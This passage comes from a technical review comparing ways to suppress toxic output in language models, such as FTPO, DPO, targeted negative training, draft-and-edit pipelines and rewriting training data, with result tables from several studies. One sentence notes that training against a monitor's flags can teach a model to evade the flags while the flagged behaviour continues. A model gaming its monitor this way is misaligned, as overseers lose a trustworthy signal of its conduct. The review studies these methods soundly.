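| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% |
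| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% |

With 8,000 patterns, FTPO and DPO removed nearly the same share of the phrases, but the DPO model's long stories scored about half as high as the FTPO model's. FTPO's limits on the logits probably explain most of the difference. When the researchers effectively removed its margin, so that training kept pushing tokens that were already ahead, writing quality fell to 20 and the model repeated single words. When they removed the target term, quality fell to 40.

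The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to DPO because it uses a single β of 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns and a β of 1, DPO lost less than 1% of its output quality but suppressed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. DPO can therefore preserve output quality if the operator accepts weaker suppression.

Paech and colleagues tested FTPO, their own method, on creative writing and used language models as judges, so the results may not carry over to insults. FTPO also worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, where suppression reached 66%. That model degraded easily, so the researchers trained only its output layer.

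### Targeted negative training

Targeted negative training, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from the same information as an editor, a draft with some tokens flagged. It doesn't need a replacement. At a flagged position, a program takes the original model's probabilities, sets the flagged token's to zero and rescales the rest. At every other position, the target is simply the original model's probabilities. The loss measures how far the model in training is from these targets:

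$$L = \alpha \sum_{t\ \text{flagged}} D(p_t^{new}\,\|\,p_t) + \sum_{t\ \text{not flagged}} D(p_t^{new}\,\|\,p_t)$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the researchers tried in both directions, and α sets the weight of the flagged positions. In the earlier example, the target for the gap is 0.80 for "risky" and 0.20 for "great". Result A diverges from that target by 0.18 and result B by 1.54, so this loss separates two results that DPO scores the same.

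Zhang and colleagues' method removes and rescales at one position at a time, so it leaves the same bias as a token ban. They are therefore not quite right that a model which matches the target at every position also matches the ideal distribution for whole responses.

The experiments used a T5 model with 220 million parameters and compared the method with two older losses, negative likelihood and unlikelihood. Both lower the probability of flagged tokens without controlling which tokens become more likely instead. The table shows results for replies to online comments, limited to settings that removed at least three quarters of the toxicity. BLEU measures word overlap with the original model's replies, and the last two columns are counts of obvious faults.

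| Training | Toxic replies | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | 1.8% | 14 | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted negative training | 1.0% | 60 | 21 | 3 |

The advantage was smaller for invented facts in news summaries. One version of the method lowered the share of summaries with invented facts from 21.3% to 3.7%, with a BLEU of 49. Unlikelihood reached 3.4% with a BLEU of 50, but it produced 324 stray question marks, compared with 67 for that version. When Zhang and colleagues repeated this test on a model with a billion parameters, they struggled to remove more than half of the invented facts with their method.

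In both tasks, the program that flagged the training examples also scored the results. The figures therefore show that the model learned to avoid what the program flags, which may not include everything a person would object to.

Zhang and colleagues warn that flagging one word can make similar, unflagged words more common. Suppose a model gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.7, "stupid" 0.2 and "risky" 0.1, and the locator flags only "idiotic". The training target is then 0.67 for "stupid" and 0.33 for "risky", so the model would write "stupid" more than three times as often as before. An operator can flag "stupid" in a later round, and the order of flagging doesn't affect the final target because each round only sets a probability to zero and rescales the others.

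Later methods also train on individual tokens. *FORGE* (2026) scores a response after each new token until toxicity passes a threshold, then removes each of the last few tokens in turn to find the one responsible. It uses that token as a target for repairing the model, whereas an editing pipeline would replace the token in the text. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning. It compares each token's probability with and without a prompt that encourages a particular flaw, and penalises only the tokens that the prompt makes more likely.

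### Changing the weights or changing the text

The next table compares the two approaches for an operator choosing between them.

| | Draft-and-edit pipeline | Preference tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The text of the draft | The weights, or a provider's tuning service |
| Cost per response | A check every time, plus edits to flagged drafts | No extra computation |
| Changing a rule | Minutes for a word list or prompt, longer for a trained locator | New training data, another training run and new tests |
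| Side effects | Damage to the drafts it edits | Possible changes to any response |
| The model's own tendency | Unchanged | Weaker, but rarely gone |
| Guarantee | Possible for exact rules, if failures lead to refusal | None |

Customers of commercial models often have to choose editing because they lack the access needed for preference tuning. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists editing after generation among the methods that avoid or minimise retraining.

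For operators with access to the weights, which method uses less compute depends on how many responses the model will write. If tuning takes 100 hours on one graphics card and the pipeline adds 0.1 seconds on the same card to each response, tuning uses less compute after 3.6 million responses, assuming the tuned model needs no checker. Each new rule also requires more tuning, and withdrawing a rule may mean going back to older weights and repeating later training.

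A mistake also affects more responses when the operator changes the weights. If a locator wrongly marks "gay" in a harmless sentence, an editor damages only that response, but training on the same marks could make the model less likely to mention gay people at all. However, tuning works in every product that uses the model, including ones with no pipeline.

Tuning can't guarantee that the model will never write an insult. One reason is that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers a response's probability only when the model happens to write that response during training, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. If a model insults customers once in 10,000 responses, a batch of 500 will contain no insult about 95% of the time.

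Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny model that completed "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so that they could calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. Standard training lowered that probability quickly and then made little further progress. Their method trains a second model to find bad outputs, which the main model then learns to avoid. This method reached a much lower probability with almost the same average reward, but took roughly twice the computation per training step.

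Training against a monitor's flags can also teach a model to avoid the flags while the behaviour they were meant to detect continues.

### Tests of editing against tuned models

Very few studies compare an editing pipeline with a tuned model on the same prompts. The Antislop experiments come close, but they compare tuning with a sampler that backtracks while the text is being generated. The sampler removed every listed pattern, while the models tuned with FTPO still produced 8% to 17% as many as the original model.

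*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) is the nearest comparison with rewriting. In its system, a model lists words that often appear in its own toxic output. When it later writes one of those words, it checks whether the sentence is toxic, rewrites it if so, and continues from the new version. Each toxic sentence and its rewrite become a training pair for DPO.

The researchers tested four models with three to eight billion parameters on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly subtle hate speech. Perspective API rated 34% to 40% of the models' responses toxic before DPO and 8% to 22% after. The same models had produced the rewrites used to make the training pairs, and at most 0.02% of those rewrites were toxic.

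The two figures don't allow a fair comparison, although rewriting looks far more effective. They come from different prompts in the same collection. The figure for rewriting also covers only rewritten text, so it leaves out toxic sentences that the models failed to notice. An operator would need to know the toxicity of everything the system releases. The result for the tuned models shows more clearly that they need a checker, because they are still toxic on 8% of difficult prompts.

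### Training on edits

An operator who already runs a pipeline can save its drafts and edits as training pairs and tune the model on them to improve it, while keeping the final check. In the earlier example with 400-token responses, editing added an average of 25 tokens per response when the locator flagged 5% of drafts. If tuning lowers that share to 1%, editing adds an average of 5 tokens, and fewer customers wait for a rewrite.

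Zhang, Jiang and Zou used CMD's method of masking and rewriting to make preference pairs from 6,000 prompts. Training Llama 3.2 3B on these pairs lowered its share of toxic responses from 26.8% to 14.4%, while training it on pairs from their own system lowered the share to 11.4%.

The paper also found that a model learned more from its own corrected output than from examples from other sources. The next table shows the share of toxic responses after DPO on three sets of pairs. People wrote the rewrites in ParaDetox, and ChatGPT generated the pairs in DetoxLLM.

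| Model | No training | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | The model's own rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

Part of this advantage may arise because the models' own rewrites and the test both drew on prompts from ToxiGen. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed the same or rose after training on the models' own rewrites.

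An operator could also train on the edited texts alone. Unlike DPO, this doesn't train the model away from the rejected drafts, but the model may learn less. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of DPO, learning from preferred responses and learning from rejected ones, and suggests that the second may help the model generalise to new kinds of prompt.

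The pairs can also train the editor. COUNT, a 2023 method from Zhang, Jiang and Zou, makes a model more likely to write the harmless version of a toxic sentence and less likely to repeat the original.

The operator needs to check the edits before training any model on them. If the pipeline sometimes changes "idiotic" to "great", DPO treats the praise as the preferred response, and training can turn an occasional editing mistake into a regular fault in the chatbot's responses. The test for contradictions between draft and edit would remove many of these pairs.

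### Editing the training data

Editing can also happen before training. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a collection of hate speech and trained models on the result. They used Qwen2.5-3B to rewrite each text, lowering the logits of tokens that a smaller model, trained on the original hate speech, identified as toxic. They sampled several versions of each text and kept the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

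The table shows four models before and after training on the rewritten texts. A prompt counts as toxic if at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The rewritten texts covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and the test added disability.

| Model | Toxic prompts, known categories | Toxic prompts, new category | Perplexity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 54% → 18% | 40% → 19% | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
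| Llama 2 7B | 59% → 16% | 55% → 18% | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 79% → 16% | 84% → 19% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 59% → 13% | 56% → 15% | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

Toxicity fell sharply, even in the new category, but the writing got worse. Perplexity more than doubled for two of the four models, and the variety of word pairs in the output fell by roughly 40% to 50% in all four. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may become more conservative and formulaic. The toxicity figures may also be too favourable, because the same classifier, Detoxify, chose the rewrites and scored the trained models.

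The rewriting method made a large difference. When Qwen2.5-3B rewrote the texts using only a prompt, training GPT-2 XL on them lowered the share of toxic prompts from 54% to 48%. Adding the smaller toxic model, still with one version of each text, lowered it to 26%.

Shao and colleagues present this as a way to clean pretraining data, but they tested it by further training existing models, which had already learned from large amounts of unedited text. The experiment supports using edited text to change an existing model's behaviour. A model trained only on edited text from the start might behave differently.
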